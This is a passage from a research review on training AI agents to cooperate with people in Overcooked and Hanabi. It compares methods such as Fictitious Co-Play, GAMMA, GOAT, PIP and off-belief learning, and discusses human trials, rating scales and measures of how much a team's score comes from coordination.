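The winning agent trained without any human games, yet it beat an agent built around a model of people. It differed in the range of partners it trained with. This might suggest that partner scores measure breadth of training and have little to do with acting like a person.

The trial doesn't fully support the conclusion. It shows that an agent can do well without human data, which is a weaker claim than doing well without being human-like. A broadly trained agent may still end up acting as people do, and this one's nearly even use of the pots was closer to human play than the clone-trained agent's.

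Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and trained their human clone on only half of this data, so the agent that lost to Fictitious Co-Play may have been a poor example of what human data can do. In Dizdarević and colleagues' Hanabi benchmark, Fictitious Co-Play scored well below a best response to a clone.

Participants also preferred the clone-trained agent, which had trained with a human model, to the population-trained agent ($p = 0.003$), although teams with either agent delivered about the same number of soups. The score therefore did not capture a difference that participants noticed.

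### The tomato soup problem

A broad pool of partners can still leave out what people want. All 96 partners in Strouse and colleagues' pool, including the clumsy ones, came from training runs that optimized the game's own reward, but a person may have other aims.

In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a test kitchen called Distant Tomato. Orders call for soups of three onions or three tomatoes, and tomato soup takes much more walking. When they ran Fictitious Co-Play there, every partner in the pool learned to cook only onion soup, and so did the final agent. If a person started a tomato soup, the agent added an onion to the pot, which made the soup worthless.

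Yu and colleagues' remedy is Hidden-Utility Self-Play. They train pairs in which one agent pursues the game's reward and the other pursues a private reward of its own,

$$R_w = \sum_k w_k\, \phi_k$$

where $\phi_k$ records an event such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and $w_k$ is a randomly chosen weight. A large weight on tomatoes produces a partner that insists on tomatoes. After removing near-duplicates, they combine these partners with others that pursue the ordinary reward, for a pool of 36, and train the final agent with all of them.

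They prove that any fixed way of playing can be explained by some private reward. This is a weak result, because a private reward of zero makes every way of playing equally good. The method's usefulness depends more on the list of events, which the designer has to choose and which needs to include the things that people care about.

| Test in Distant Tomato | Fictitious Co-Play | Hidden-Utility Self-Play |
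|---|---|---|
| Score with a script that only puts tomatoes in pots | 15.6 | 277.9 |
| Score with a script that alternates between adding tomatoes and delivering | 177.9 | 234.6 |
| Score with people who preferred onions | 343.7 | 340.3 |
| Wrong ingredients added to part-filled tomato pots, with people | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Tomatoes added to part-filled tomato pots, with people | 0 | 1.41 |

The two agents did equally well with people who preferred onions. They differed only when the partner wanted something that the game's reward discouraged. The scripted partners probably exaggerate this difference, because a script keeps adding tomatoes however badly the game goes. Yu and colleagues point out that a person who wants a high score may switch to the agent's strategy instead. The score then looks fine even though the person has done all the adapting.

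The trial with 60 volunteers therefore had two stages. In the first, participants played however they liked and ranked the agents by helpfulness. They clearly preferred the agent trained with private rewards. In the second, they tried to score as highly as possible. The same agent was well ahead in Counter Circuit and in Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots, but about level with the others in the two simplest kitchens.

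Strouse and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They warned that their method may produce poor partners if a game's reward fits poorly with how people approach the task, and that it does not guarantee that the agent's policy will match its partners' preferences, intentions or welfare. In the tomato kitchen, a harmless example, an agent with a good average score works against what its partner is trying to do.

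### Whether human data still helps

Designers can guess people's preferences, as Yu and colleagues did, or learn about them from recordings. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), Liang, Chen and colleagues ran a single trial comparing agents trained with simulated partners and agents trained on human games. They also introduced a way to combine the two sources.

Their method, GAMMA, starts with recordings of games between simulated partners, between people, or both. It trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses each recording into a short list of numbers $z$ and then uses $z$ to predict the player's moves. The numbers come to represent a style of play, perhaps a fast cook who goes clockwise. New values of $z$ produce new partners, including ones whose style falls between those in the recordings. The agent then trains by reinforcement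 learning with a fresh partner $\mu_z$ in each game and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z)}\left[S(\pi, \mu_z)\right]$$

where $p(z)$ is the distribution that supplies the styles. A version called GAMMA-HA makes use of a few human games. It trains first on simulated partners, continues training on the human games, and then centres $p(z)$ on the average style found in those games. The agent still meets a variety of partners, but more of them resemble people.

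Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people on Prolific to play one-minute games in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a harder version called Multi-strategy Counter. In the harder kitchen, cooks can make onion or tomato soup and can ruin a pot by mixing the wrong ingredients. There, the agent trained with an ordinary behavior clone outscored Fictitious Co-Play and two later methods that also rely on simulated variety, contradicting Strouse and colleagues' result.

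The difference may come from the kitchens. Strouse and colleagues averaged over five kitchens with a single recipe, so there was little to learn from a human model beyond routes and speed. Multi-strategy Counter has more than one recipe, and a simulated pool may miss one entirely. The pool from CoMeDi, a later method, contained no tomato cooks. CoMeDi looks for partners that use different conventions but can still play together, and onion and tomato cooks spoil each other's soups. GAMMA made better use of this pool but still never learned to use tomatoes, because its generator can fill in gaps between recorded styles but can't add one that is missing from all the recordings.

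Simulated variety worked well when the pool of partners was better. In the harder kitchen, GAMMA scored 88 using partners from Maximum Entropy Population-based training, a version of Fictitious Co-Play that rewards partners for being different from one another, while an agent trained directly with the same pool scored 64. GAMMA-HA did best, beating the strongest agent trained without a generator by 60% in Counter Circuit and 43% in the harder kitchen.

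So human data helped most when designers used it to decide which part of a large, varied set of simulated partners to concentrate on. It was less dependable alone. A generator trained only on human games beat the ordinary clone in one kitchen but not in the other, probably because it had just 20 to 50 recordings to learn from. These results don't fully support either side of the dispute, since variety matters, but it matters more when it includes what people actually do.

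### Newer ways to find useful partners

Three later methods do without human games and look for simulated partners that are more useful to train with.

GOAT, which Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, takes GAMMA's generator and adds an opponent that searches it for partners the agent handles badly. The simplest search would look for the partners with which the agent scores lowest, but it tends to find useless ones. When Chaudhary and colleagues tried this, it kept returning to partners that earned very little, such as one that stood still in a corner. GOAT looks instead for the partner $\rho$ with the highest regret,

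$$S(\rho, \rho) - S(\pi, \rho)$$

which is what the partner earns with a copy of itself minus what it earns with the agent. A partner that never moves earns nothing with its copy, so its regret can't be above zero. A tomato cook that earns 100 with its copy and 20 with the agent has a regret of 80, and the agent gets to practise with it. Once the agent has learned to handle tomato cooks, their regret falls and the search moves on. The generator itself stays frozen, so the search can't invent partners that sabotage the game.

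In Chaudhary and colleagues' trial with 40 people, GOAT did not differ significantly from GAMMA in Counter Circuit but scored 38% higher in Multi-strategy Counter. In the second kitchen, it also outscored an agent trained with a behavior clone, which had outscored Liang and colleagues' simulated-pool methods there. However, the trial used the version of GAMMA that had only simulated partners and did not include GAMMA-HA, so it doesn't show whether a better search can replace human data.

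State blocking, published in May 2026, doesn't need a generator. During training, partners lose reward for coming close to a randomly chosen position, so they learn other ways to do the task, such as taking a different route when the usual corridor is blocked. The agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself, without being told which position its partner is avoiding. Over time, the method blocks essential places less often, such as the spot where cooks pick up plates, because the agent learns little from a partner that can't reach the plates.

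The agent did better when it trained with both blocked partners and copies of itself. In Counter Circuit, it averaged 168 in cross-play, compared with 38 without the blocked partners and 69 without the copies. With people, it had the highest score in all five standard kitchens, beating both Fictitious Co-Play and GAMMA. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and participants gave it the highest ratings for smooth teamwork. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* presents the low collision rate as a sign of flexible adaptation, but an agent that always gives way would also have few collisions. The paper does not describe any of the rivals in the trial as trained on human games.

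In these versions of Overcooked, the agent can always see its partner. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies a burrito-making game in which each cook sees only a 7-by-7 window around itself. Its agent, PIP, trains with generated partners, as GAMMA does, but also learns to estimate the position and next action of a partner it can't see. PIP can check these estimates against the partner's actual position and moves during training, but during play it has only its own observations.

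In October 2026, they reported a trial in which 66 people each played one two-minute game with each of three agents.

| Agent | Average score with people | Participants who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|
| PIP | 476.0 | 48 |
| GOAT | 370.4 | 8 |
| GAMMA | 355.7 | 10 |

GOAT's advantage over GAMMA nearly vanished in the new game. With simulated partners, even Fictitious Co-Play matched GAMMA in three of the four burrito kitchens. The gains from newer ways of producing varied training partners may therefore depend on the game, and possibly on how carefully each team tunes its rivals' methods. PIP's lead is easier to explain, because a cook who can't see the other has to guess where they are. Yang and colleagues did not test any agent trained on human games either.

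These trials show that an agent can be a good partner in small cooking games without training on human data. It's still unclear how much human data would improve the best of the newer methods, because no trial has compared GOAT, state blocking or PIP with an agent that uses human data, such as GAMMA-HA.

### Signs of adaptation

A rising partner score doesn't show that these agents adapt, and people's comments about them are weak evidence that they do. One of Liang and colleagues' participants began leaving onions on the counter to save time, saw the agent do the same, and concluded that it had learned this from the participant. It may have, but an agent that always leaves onions on the counter would have given the same impression.

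Ni and colleagues tested adaptation more directly in Overcooked, with simulated partners. They grouped ten training partners by how well they played together. The similarity of partners A and B is the sum of their two cross-play scores divided by the sum of their two self-play scores. If each earns 200 points with its own training partner but both mixed pairs earn 50, the similarity is $100/400$, or 0.25, and the two probably belong in different groups. They trained one specialist for each group. During a game, their agent predicts what its partner intends to do, judges which group the partner most resembles, and switches to that group's specialist.

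With the whole kitchen in view, this agent matched or beat a single best response to the pool in six of seven kitchens. In Counter Circuit, its lead grew as Ni and colleagues increased the pool from 5 partners to 75. They also measured how often each agent chose the move that the partner's own training partner would have made. The switching agent did so more often than the single best response. A rival method did so even more often but had a lower average score, so this measure is only a rough guide to good play.

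Yang and colleagues set the signal from PIP's partner estimates to zero, left everything else in place, and compared how the two versions played with simulated partners. They made similar choices while the partner was in view. Their choices differed more once the partner had left, until it had been gone so long that the estimates were of little use. The version without the signal scored lower, especially with partners who were often out of sight.

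So PIP's estimates affect its choices. But knowing roughly where a hidden partner is would help even an agent that plays the same way with everyone, so the test doesn't show that PIP treats a partner who goes clockwise differently from one who goes anticlockwise. In the trial, people rated PIP's adaptability at 4.89 out of 7, compared with 3.29 for GAMMA and 3.11 for GOAT. They also rated PIP higher in the other five survey categories, by broadly similar margins, so the adaptability rating may just reflect that they liked playing with it.

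## Whether people can predict and understand the agent

PIP learned to estimate where a hidden partner was and what that partner would do next. The person playing with an agent also needs some idea of what it is about to do and why, and an agent that predicts people well can still confuse them.

### Predictability and legibility

Suppose the red stack in Hanabi has reached 2 and the person holds the red 3 without knowing it. The agent can use a token to hint "red". Whether the hint is worth the token depends on how the person will respond, so the agent has to predict the response.

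The agent's predictability is how well a person can guess, before it moves, whether it will give a hint, discard or play. A hint's legibility is how easily the person can tell what it is for. For example, "red" might mean that the card is ready to play or that the person should keep it for later.

An agent can have one of these properties without the other. People can't see their own cards, so they often can't foresee a hint about them, yet they may understand it immediately. A person may also know for certain that the agent is about to hint a colour but have no idea what the hint will mean.

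Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, defined predictability and legibility as inferences in opposite directions. For predictability, the observer knows the goal and expects a certain movement, while for legibility, the observer sees the movement and infers the goal. For example, if a robot arm reaches for one of two cups standing side by side, someone who knows which cup it is reaching for will expect a straight line. But the straight lines to the two cups look much alike at the start, so an arm that swings out to the left makes it clear sooner that it is reaching for the left cup. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict.

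The same reasoning applies to hints. Let $g$ be the purpose of a hint and $a$ the hint itself. Predictability depends on $P(a \mid g)$ and legibility on $P(g \mid a)$, and Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

Suppose two agents each want their partner to play a card half the time and to keep it the other half. One always hints the colour. The other hints the colour 60% of the time when it wants the card played and 5% of the time when it wants the card kept, and otherwise hints the number. The figures in the table are for a person who knows these habits and always makes the more likely guess.

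| Agent | Person who knows the purpose foresees the hint | Person who hears the hint guesses the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Always hints the colour | 100% | 50% |
| Varies its hints | 78% | 78% |

When the second agent hints a colour, the chance that it wants the card played is $0.6/(0.6 + 0.05)$, or 92%. The first agent is perfectly predictable, but its hints say nothing about their purpose. (For a trained policy, "purpose" is shorthand for the response from the partner that makes the hint pay off.)

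In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa had a robot exaggerate its movements to show what it was reaching for. This made its goal clearer to novice users up to a point, after which the movement became confusing and people grew less confident that they knew the robot's intent. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), Dragan tested motion planned to be either predictable or legible on a physical task that people and a robot did together. Her results suggest that both kinds of motion improve performance and raise people's trust and comfort.

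### Off-belief learning

Self-play agents give hints that outsiders can't read, because the meaning depends on a private code. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a training method that needs no such code. In the paper's example, a partner points out a green card. The holder now knows that the card is green because the rules guarantee it, which makes this grounded information. The holder may also conclude that the card is playable, but only by relying on a convention.

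In ordinary self-play, the agent interprets past moves and plans future ones using the same policy. If that policy happens to name green for playable cards, the partner learns to play them, which makes naming green more useful, and a code forms. Off-belief learning breaks this loop with two policies. The agent interprets everything that has happened so far as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen it, but plans as if everyone will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. The value of a position to player $i$ is

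$$V(\tau^i) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi_0)\; W(\tau)$$

where $\tau^i$ is what the player has seen, $\tau$ is a possible full history of the game (including the hidden cards), $P$ is the probability of that history if everyone had been following $\pi_0$, and $W(\tau)$ is the score to expect if everyone follows $\pi_1$ from there.

If $\pi_0$ picks moves at random, a hint conveys only its literal content, because a random player's choices reveal nothing about the cards that player can see. The agent still learns to give useful hints, since it expects its partner to act sensibly on that information.

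Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without affecting the score, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. She can also earn the team 1 point by ending the game, and Bob can earn it half a point by declining to guess.

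Self-play agents use the light as a code, but some runs settle on "on means dog" and others on "on means cat". When agents from different runs meet, they win 10 points in about half the pairings and lose 10 in the rest. A Bob trained with off-belief learning treats the light as random, so after seeing it his best option is to take the half point. Alice therefore gives up points to remove the barrier, and any two agents trained this way earn 5 points together.

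The split between past and future matters because an Alice trained simply as a best response to a random partner also expects Bob's guess to be random. Removing the barrier would be pointless, so she ends the game for 1 point.

In Hanabi, off-belief agents that started from a random $\pi_0$ (level 1) averaged 20.92 points with copies of themselves and 20.85 with agents from other runs. They knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they played. An agent can do better by also considering why its partner chose a hint, so Hu and colleagues repeat the process with the level 1 policy as $\pi_0$. The resulting level 2 agent interprets a hint as coming from someone who shares useful facts. If its partner avoids an apparently good move, it infers that the partner probably knows something that makes the move worse. Level 4 agents averaged 24.10 points with copies of themselves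 and 23.76 with agents from other runs. With a clone of human players, the average rose from 13.56 at level 1 to 16.76 at level 4.

Hu and colleagues prove that a given $\pi_0$ leads to only one $\pi_1$, so separate training runs should produce the same policy. The proof covers games in which players take turns. If both players act at once, as in the lever game, there is no earlier move to interpret, and off-belief learning amounts to self-play.

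The method improves legibility more than predictability. Hu and colleagues point out that people discard as predictably as possible in Hanabi, and that their agents don't capture this. Predictable discards let the partner see which card is about to go and give a hint in time to save it.

### SmartBot against Other-Play

None of this shows what people think of such partners. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) were among the first to ask them, in a trial reported in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. They compared Other-Play, which was trained with shuffled colours to work with unfamiliar partners, with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. At the time, Other-Play was the strongest learned agent in cross-play, and SmartBot was the strongest rule-based agent in self-play. Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to like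 it more.

Each of 29 people played three games with one agent and then three with the other, without knowing which was which. After every game, they rated twelve statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions". After all six games, they compared the two agents on eight questions.

The scores did not differ significantly ($p = .709$). With 29 people, the study may have missed a moderate difference between the agents, because scores in this game depend so much on the deck. People scored higher in their second set of games than in their first, so they were still learning.

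Participants' preferences were much clearer, and they favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, felt they understood it better and that it understood them better, and thought it was more reliable, played better and understood the game better. They were split on the remaining question, about mental workload. Some found Other-Play undemanding only because they had given up trying to work with it.

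Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one of them twice, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference rating. The table shows their total scores out of 75 over three games with each agent, along with those of the participant who scored the most overall.

| Participant | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Preference for SmartBot (7 is strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|
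| 6 | 57 | 28 | 7 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | 7 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | 7 |
| 2 | 68 | 54 | 6 |

Participant 20 did twice as well with Other-Play and still strongly preferred SmartBot.

Siu and colleagues compared 19 people who rated their own experience above 5 out of 7 with the other ten. The two groups rated SmartBot similarly, but the experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than the novices did for teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding. These comparisons treat each person's three games as separate observations, so they probably overstate how certain the difference is. Still, the difference is large, and Siu and colleagues offer a plausible reason for it. Experts recognise familiar situations and know what usually follows, but this helps little with a partner who plays in unfamiliar ways.

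The trial did not measure whether people could predict the learned agent, although MIT's news article on it, *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, reported that they found the agent "unpredictable, unreliable, and untrustworthy". Nobody had to guess the agent's next move. The survey item that Siu and colleagues label as predictability was "The agent is not a reliable teammate", but someone can call a partner unreliable because they know what it will do. Answers to this item after individual games did not differ significantly between the two agents. They did differ in the final comparison, which asked which agent was more reliable.

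### Eight agents and 241 players

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, followed this with a larger trial to test whether they could predict which agents people would like from measurements taken without people. They first had each agent in a large set play 125 games with every other agent, then chose eight for the human trial: a random player, SmartBot, another rule-based agent called HolmesBot, Other-Play, off-belief agents of levels 1, 2 and 4, and Any-Play, which trains for variety in a similar way to Fictitious Co-Play.

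Each of the 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each didn't count. Participants earned more for higher scores. Siu and colleagues added up the answers to six statements to get a teamwork rating from 0 to 35. The statements covered teamwork, trust, predictability, whether each player understood the other's intentions, and whether the team would do well in future. Siu and colleagues published only the sum, so we can't tell from this trial how predictable people found each agent.

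The next table gives the correlation ($r$) between various measures and the teamwork rating, with and without the random player.

| Measure | All agents | Without the random player |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the person who gave the rating | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score with unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of moves | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
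| Discarding a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card it knows can't be played | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Playing a card it knows is playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The score a person achieved with an agent was only weakly related to how they rated it. The correlation was 0.20, so scores account for about 4% of the variation in ratings. On the fitted line, ten extra points in Hanabi correspond to about two extra points on the 35-point rating scale. The relationship may be weak partly because each person's score comes from only three games and depends heavily on the deck.

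The random player distorts several of these figures because it is so unlike the others. With it included, people seem to like agents that knowingly play unplayable cards. This pattern is accidental, because people hated the random player, which loses its lives so fast that it seldom learns enough about a card to make this mistake.

The right-hand column is more informative, but its data come from only seven agents. Apart from the person's own score, each measure has one value per agent, so any trait that well-liked agents happen to share will correlate with high ratings. Siu and colleagues tried to fit all the measures together, but the measures were too closely related to give a stable result. The correlations can therefore suggest what to study next, but can't show which trait people were responding to.

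Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people can prefer a learned agent to a rule-based one. They also scored higher with people than Other-Play and Any-Play did, even though those two had the best cross-play scores with unrelated agents. In these comparisons between whole agents, the agents that people rated higher also scored higher with people but had lower cross-play scores.

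The comparison of Other-Play with SmartBot is less clear, because Siu and colleagues describe it inconsistently. In the main text, they say the two agents' ratings were comparable, in agreement with their earlier trial, although people in that trial clearly preferred SmartBot. In the appendix, they say that Other-Play and Any-Play were rated markedly lower than the other agents, which would include SmartBot. The larger trial therefore can't count as a replication of the preference found in 2021.

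### Surprise or visible blunders

People may dislike an agent because it makes obvious mistakes, so their dislike doesn't show that they find it unpredictable.

Siu and colleagues tested this with moves that are clearly mistakes. An agent should never discard a card it knows is playable, since playing it is better whatever the partner does, and it should never play a card it knows will fail. Across the seven non-random agents, a one-percentage-point increase in the rate of discarding cards known to be playable was associated with a teamwork rating about nine points lower, the steepest slope of any measure with a significant correlation. However, the agents made such discards on at most 0.5% of their turns, so a difference of a full percentage point is outside the observed range. Over that range, the fitted line implies a difference of about 4.5 points.

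Participants could also press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed "questionable", with no definition or examples. In 43% of the presses that followed the agent playing a card, the agent had information showing that the card would fail. In 13% of the presses that followed a discard, it had information showing that the discarded card was playable. Both kinds of move are rare, so people evidently notice them. The paper doesn't report how many of these presses came from games with the random player, which makes such mistakes often.

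The button ties a complaint to a particular move, which a survey can't do, so this is the best evidence that blunders matter. But more than half of the complaints about plays, and 87% of those about discards, were about moves that were not wrong in this strict sense. Some of these may have been good moves that the person didn't understand.

Blunders may not explain why people disliked Other-Play either. Siu and colleagues suggest that Other-Play and Any-Play were rated low partly because they often played cards that were certain to fail given the information they had. In games between agents, they did so on 1.2% of turns, compared with 1.0% for the well-liked off-belief agents of levels 2 and 4. At about 33 turns per player, that is one extra blunder per player every 15 games. The gap could be wider in games with people, whose hints Other-Play may misread, but Siu and colleagues don't report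 blunder rates by agent for those games.

The two explanations also overlap. People expect a partner to play sensibly, so the first blunder surprises them, but by the third they may have come to expect it. One participant in 2021 complained of Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". That person had noticed a pattern and could probably have predicted what the agent would do with the next card they hinted.

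Agents that spread their moves more evenly over the 20 options had higher ratings, which is weak evidence against the idea that people want a repetitive partner. But an agent can use all its options and still be easy to predict if the position always makes clear which move is right. HolmesBot, which had the least variety of the eight agents, also tended to lose early, so it seldom reached the later stages where other moves make sense.

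A researcher could separate the explanations by pausing the game and asking the person what the agent will do next. The answers would measure predictability directly and could be compared with the ratings of agents that blunder equally often. To measure legibility, the researcher could ask, just after a hint, what the agent wanted, and check the answer against what the agent's policy relied on. Neither trial by Siu and colleagues did this. For now, the safest reading of the 2021 result is that people found Other-Play a frustrating partner, for reasons that probably include both unfamiliar conventions and plain mistakes.

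### Scales for rating a partner

Most trials use their own survey questions, which makes ratings hard to compare. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two standard questionnaires, tested with 409 people in three settings: Hanabi, fact-checking with a chatbot, and a route planner for electric cars.

The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner's behavior, each rated from 1 to 6. They cover, for example, whether the partner made its aims clear, behaved predictably and responded to guidance. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements divided into three groups: the team, the person's own contribution and the partner's contribution.

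In the Hanabi study, 94 students each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers, and two with Rainbow, an agent that had learned by playing with Piers. The table gives their average answers. Its second row combines the three statements closest to transparency.

| Statements | Person | Piers | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity, whole scale | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
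| Transparency | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Predictability | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Teaming perception, whole scale | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Teaming perception, own contribution only | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Both scales ranked the partners in the order Attig and colleagues expected, though the difference in teaming perception between the person and Piers was not significant. This test was fairly easy to pass, because agents that learn with a single partner usually play badly with anyone else, and Rainbow had learned only with Piers. Participants also found out whether each partner was a person or a program before they filled in the questionnaire, which may have raised the human partner's ratings.

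The students rated Piers as predictable as another person, which fits the idea that people can foresee what an agent will do if its rules come from human play. But Rainbow scored badly on all 14 statements, and a statistical analysis showed that the statements mostly measure one thing. Scores on the scale also correlated strongly with how competent people thought the partner was (0.65 to 0.84, depending on the study and partner). A low predictability score may therefore reflect little more than a bad experience with the partner. The trials with Other-Play have the same ambiguity.

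The statements about one's own contribution worked worst. People rated their own effort highly regardless of their partner, perhaps because players can't opt out of cooperating in Hanabi. In the chatbot study, where participants could choose how much to engage, these statements were more consistent with one another.

### Ratings or scores

If a human-compatible agent is one that works well with people under the conventions they use, the score measures compatibility more directly than people's ratings do. People can enjoy playing with a partner who loses games or misjudge how much a partner contributed, and one glaring mistake may affect all their ratings.

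But a good score may not reflect how hard the person had to work for it. A team may reach 24 points because the person spent the game working out how to humour a stubborn partner. Strouse and colleagues' participants preferred one of two Overcooked agents even though they had scored about the same with both. Ratings pick up these differences, which bear on whether people would choose to work with the agent again without being paid.

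Ratings and scores may also be linked over time. A person whose hints are wasted may stop giving them, which would lower the score. Siu and colleagues suspect that loss of trust changes how much effort people put in, and point out that agents trained on games between people would not have encountered this. Each person in their trials played at most four games with an agent, probably too few for the effect to show. Attig and colleagues have yet to compare their scales with game scores or error rates, so nobody knows whether a low rating after two games predicts a low score after twenty.

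## How much of the score comes from coordination

A team can score well because the partners coordinate, because one of them completes most of the task, or because the person adjusts to whatever the agent does. Carroll and colleagues warned that in Dota 2 and Capture the Flag, a mixed team of people and AI may win because of the AI's individual skill. A player with faster reactions and better aim helps its side win even if it ignores its teammates, so a mixed team's wins may be poor evidence of how well an agent works with people.

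### The gain from teaming

One way to separate coordination from individual skill is to subtract what the two players would produce separately. Let $\varnothing$ stand for an empty place in the kitchen. The gain from teaming is then

$$G(\pi, h) = S(\pi, h) - S(\pi, \varnothing) - S(\varnothing, h)$$

where the last two terms are the scores that the agent and the person earn alone.

Suppose the same person cooks with two different agents. All the numbers in this table are invented.

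| | Fast agent | Modest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 160 | 50 |
| Person alone | 60 | 60 |
| Team | 180 | 150 |
| Gain from teaming | −40 | +40 |

The fast agent has the higher partner score, but its team earns less than the two cooks would earn in separate kitchens, perhaps because the cooks keep bumping into each other. The modest agent's team earns more than its cooks would separately, perhaps because one cook passes onions while the other fills the pots.

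This baseline is demanding because two cooks in separate kitchens have twice as many pots. In a kitchen with one busy pot, even good partners may have a negative gain. A researcher can also compare the team with its better member alone, which gives +20 for the fast agent and +90 for the modest one. Neither comparison is informative in Forced Coordination, where a lone cook scores nothing and the whole team score counts as gain. Neither is possible in Hanabi, because nobody can play it alone.

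When Carroll and colleagues cleaned their recordings of two people playing together, they discarded games that scored below a rough estimate of what one person could earn alone. For games of about 1,200 steps, they estimated this at 220 points in Cramped Room, 150 in Coordination Ring and 180 in Counter Circuit. So a pair of people can also do worse than one person.

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) measures the value of coordination using two programs that involve no learning. Each program controls both cooks in a kitchen called Optional Collaboration, where soups that mix onions and tomatoes earn more points, and the cooks can make them by passing ingredients over a central counter. The cooks earned 306 points when they worked separately on soups with one ingredient and 408 when they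 shared ingredients, even though sharing took some time. Coordination was therefore worth about 100 points.

Paleja and colleagues used Fictitious Co-Play to train an agent that earned only 295 with its training partner, and people who played with it could not get far above the separate cooks' score. The researchers attribute this to the random partners in the training pool, which may teach the agent to do everything itself. Strouse and colleagues' agent fits this explanation because it cooked well even with untrained partners.

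Paleja and colleagues also changed the game so that both cooks move at the same time, because an agent's superhuman speed could otherwise dominate the score. This removes one individual advantage before the trial starts, rather than subtracting its effect from the score afterwards.

### Solo and expert baselines in the CoMeDi trial

Few trials include a person playing alone as a baseline. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) included this baseline and an expert human partner in its tests of CoMeDi, a method for producing training partners with different conventions.

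CoMeDi trains partners one after another. Each new partner $\pi_n$ should score well with a copy of itself but badly with $\pi^*$, the earlier partner it gets on with best. If it scored well with both, its convention would not be new. Training on these two goals alone produces saboteurs. A cook might put a plate in an odd place at the start of the game, see whether the other cook picks it up as its copy would, and stop working if not. Sarkar and colleagues therefore add a third term, and the new partner maximizes

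$$S(\pi_n, \pi_n) - \alpha\, S(\pi_n, \pi^*) + \beta\, S_M(\pi_n, \pi^*)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights and $S_M$ is the score in "mixed play". These games open with moves drawn at random from both partners, then continue with $\pi_n$ playing both cooks. Since an odd opening may now lead to a normal game, sabotage costs reward. The final agent learns from a pool of eight such partners.

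In the trial, 25 people recruited on Prolific played two games alone in each kitchen, then two 40-second games with each of four agents. The table shows the average number of soups per game.

| Agent | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 4.72 | 3.68 |
| CoMeDi without mixed play | 4.28 | 2.48 |
| Self-play | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| ADAP, which rewards partners for choosing different actions | 3.36 | 2.24 |

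Eight other people played in person with a human expert who had practised adapting to different styles. They averaged 3.25 soups in Coordination Ring, fewer than people averaged with CoMeDi ($p = 0.045$). CoMeDi's lead over the expert was clearer in Cramped Room ($p < 10^{-4}$). The comparison uses different groups of people, but the expert's partners had already played with all the agents, so practice probably favoured the expert.

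Sarkar and colleagues call this surpassing human-level performance. That is accurate for the team score, but CoMeDi may have been faster than the expert and no better at coordinating. One participant wrote that in Cramped Room the agent "could work by himself, literally" and still reach 100 points, which is five soups. If that were true, the person would have added nothing, since the average team made 4.72. This is one person's impression, and Sarkar and colleagues did not check it by running the agent alone. Their charts show the person's solo average next to the team scores, so the agent's solo score is the only other number needed to work out how much coordination contributed.

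Running the agent alone would be easy, but its solo score could understate what it can do, because an agent that has always had a partner may stop moving when it is alone in the kitchen.

There is some evidence of coordination in Coordination Ring. Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier to match situations from the games to the eight conventions, and about half clearly matched one. The most common match was the first convention for twenty players, the eighth for three and the third for two. CoMeDi could evidently play in more than one way, but the matches don't show whether the agent followed the person or the person followed the agent. The agent has no memory, so it can't keep to an arrangement made earlier in the game, and one participant noticed that it would break a "flow" after a while.

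### Counting what partners do for each other

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measured cooperation from the record of play instead of from scores. They used STRIPS, a notation from 1971 that describes an action by the facts that must hold before it and the facts that it makes true or false. Putting an onion on a counter makes "onion on counter" true, and picking the onion up requires it. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the earlier one supplies what the later one needs:

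$$\text{add}(a_j^{t}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{t+k})$$

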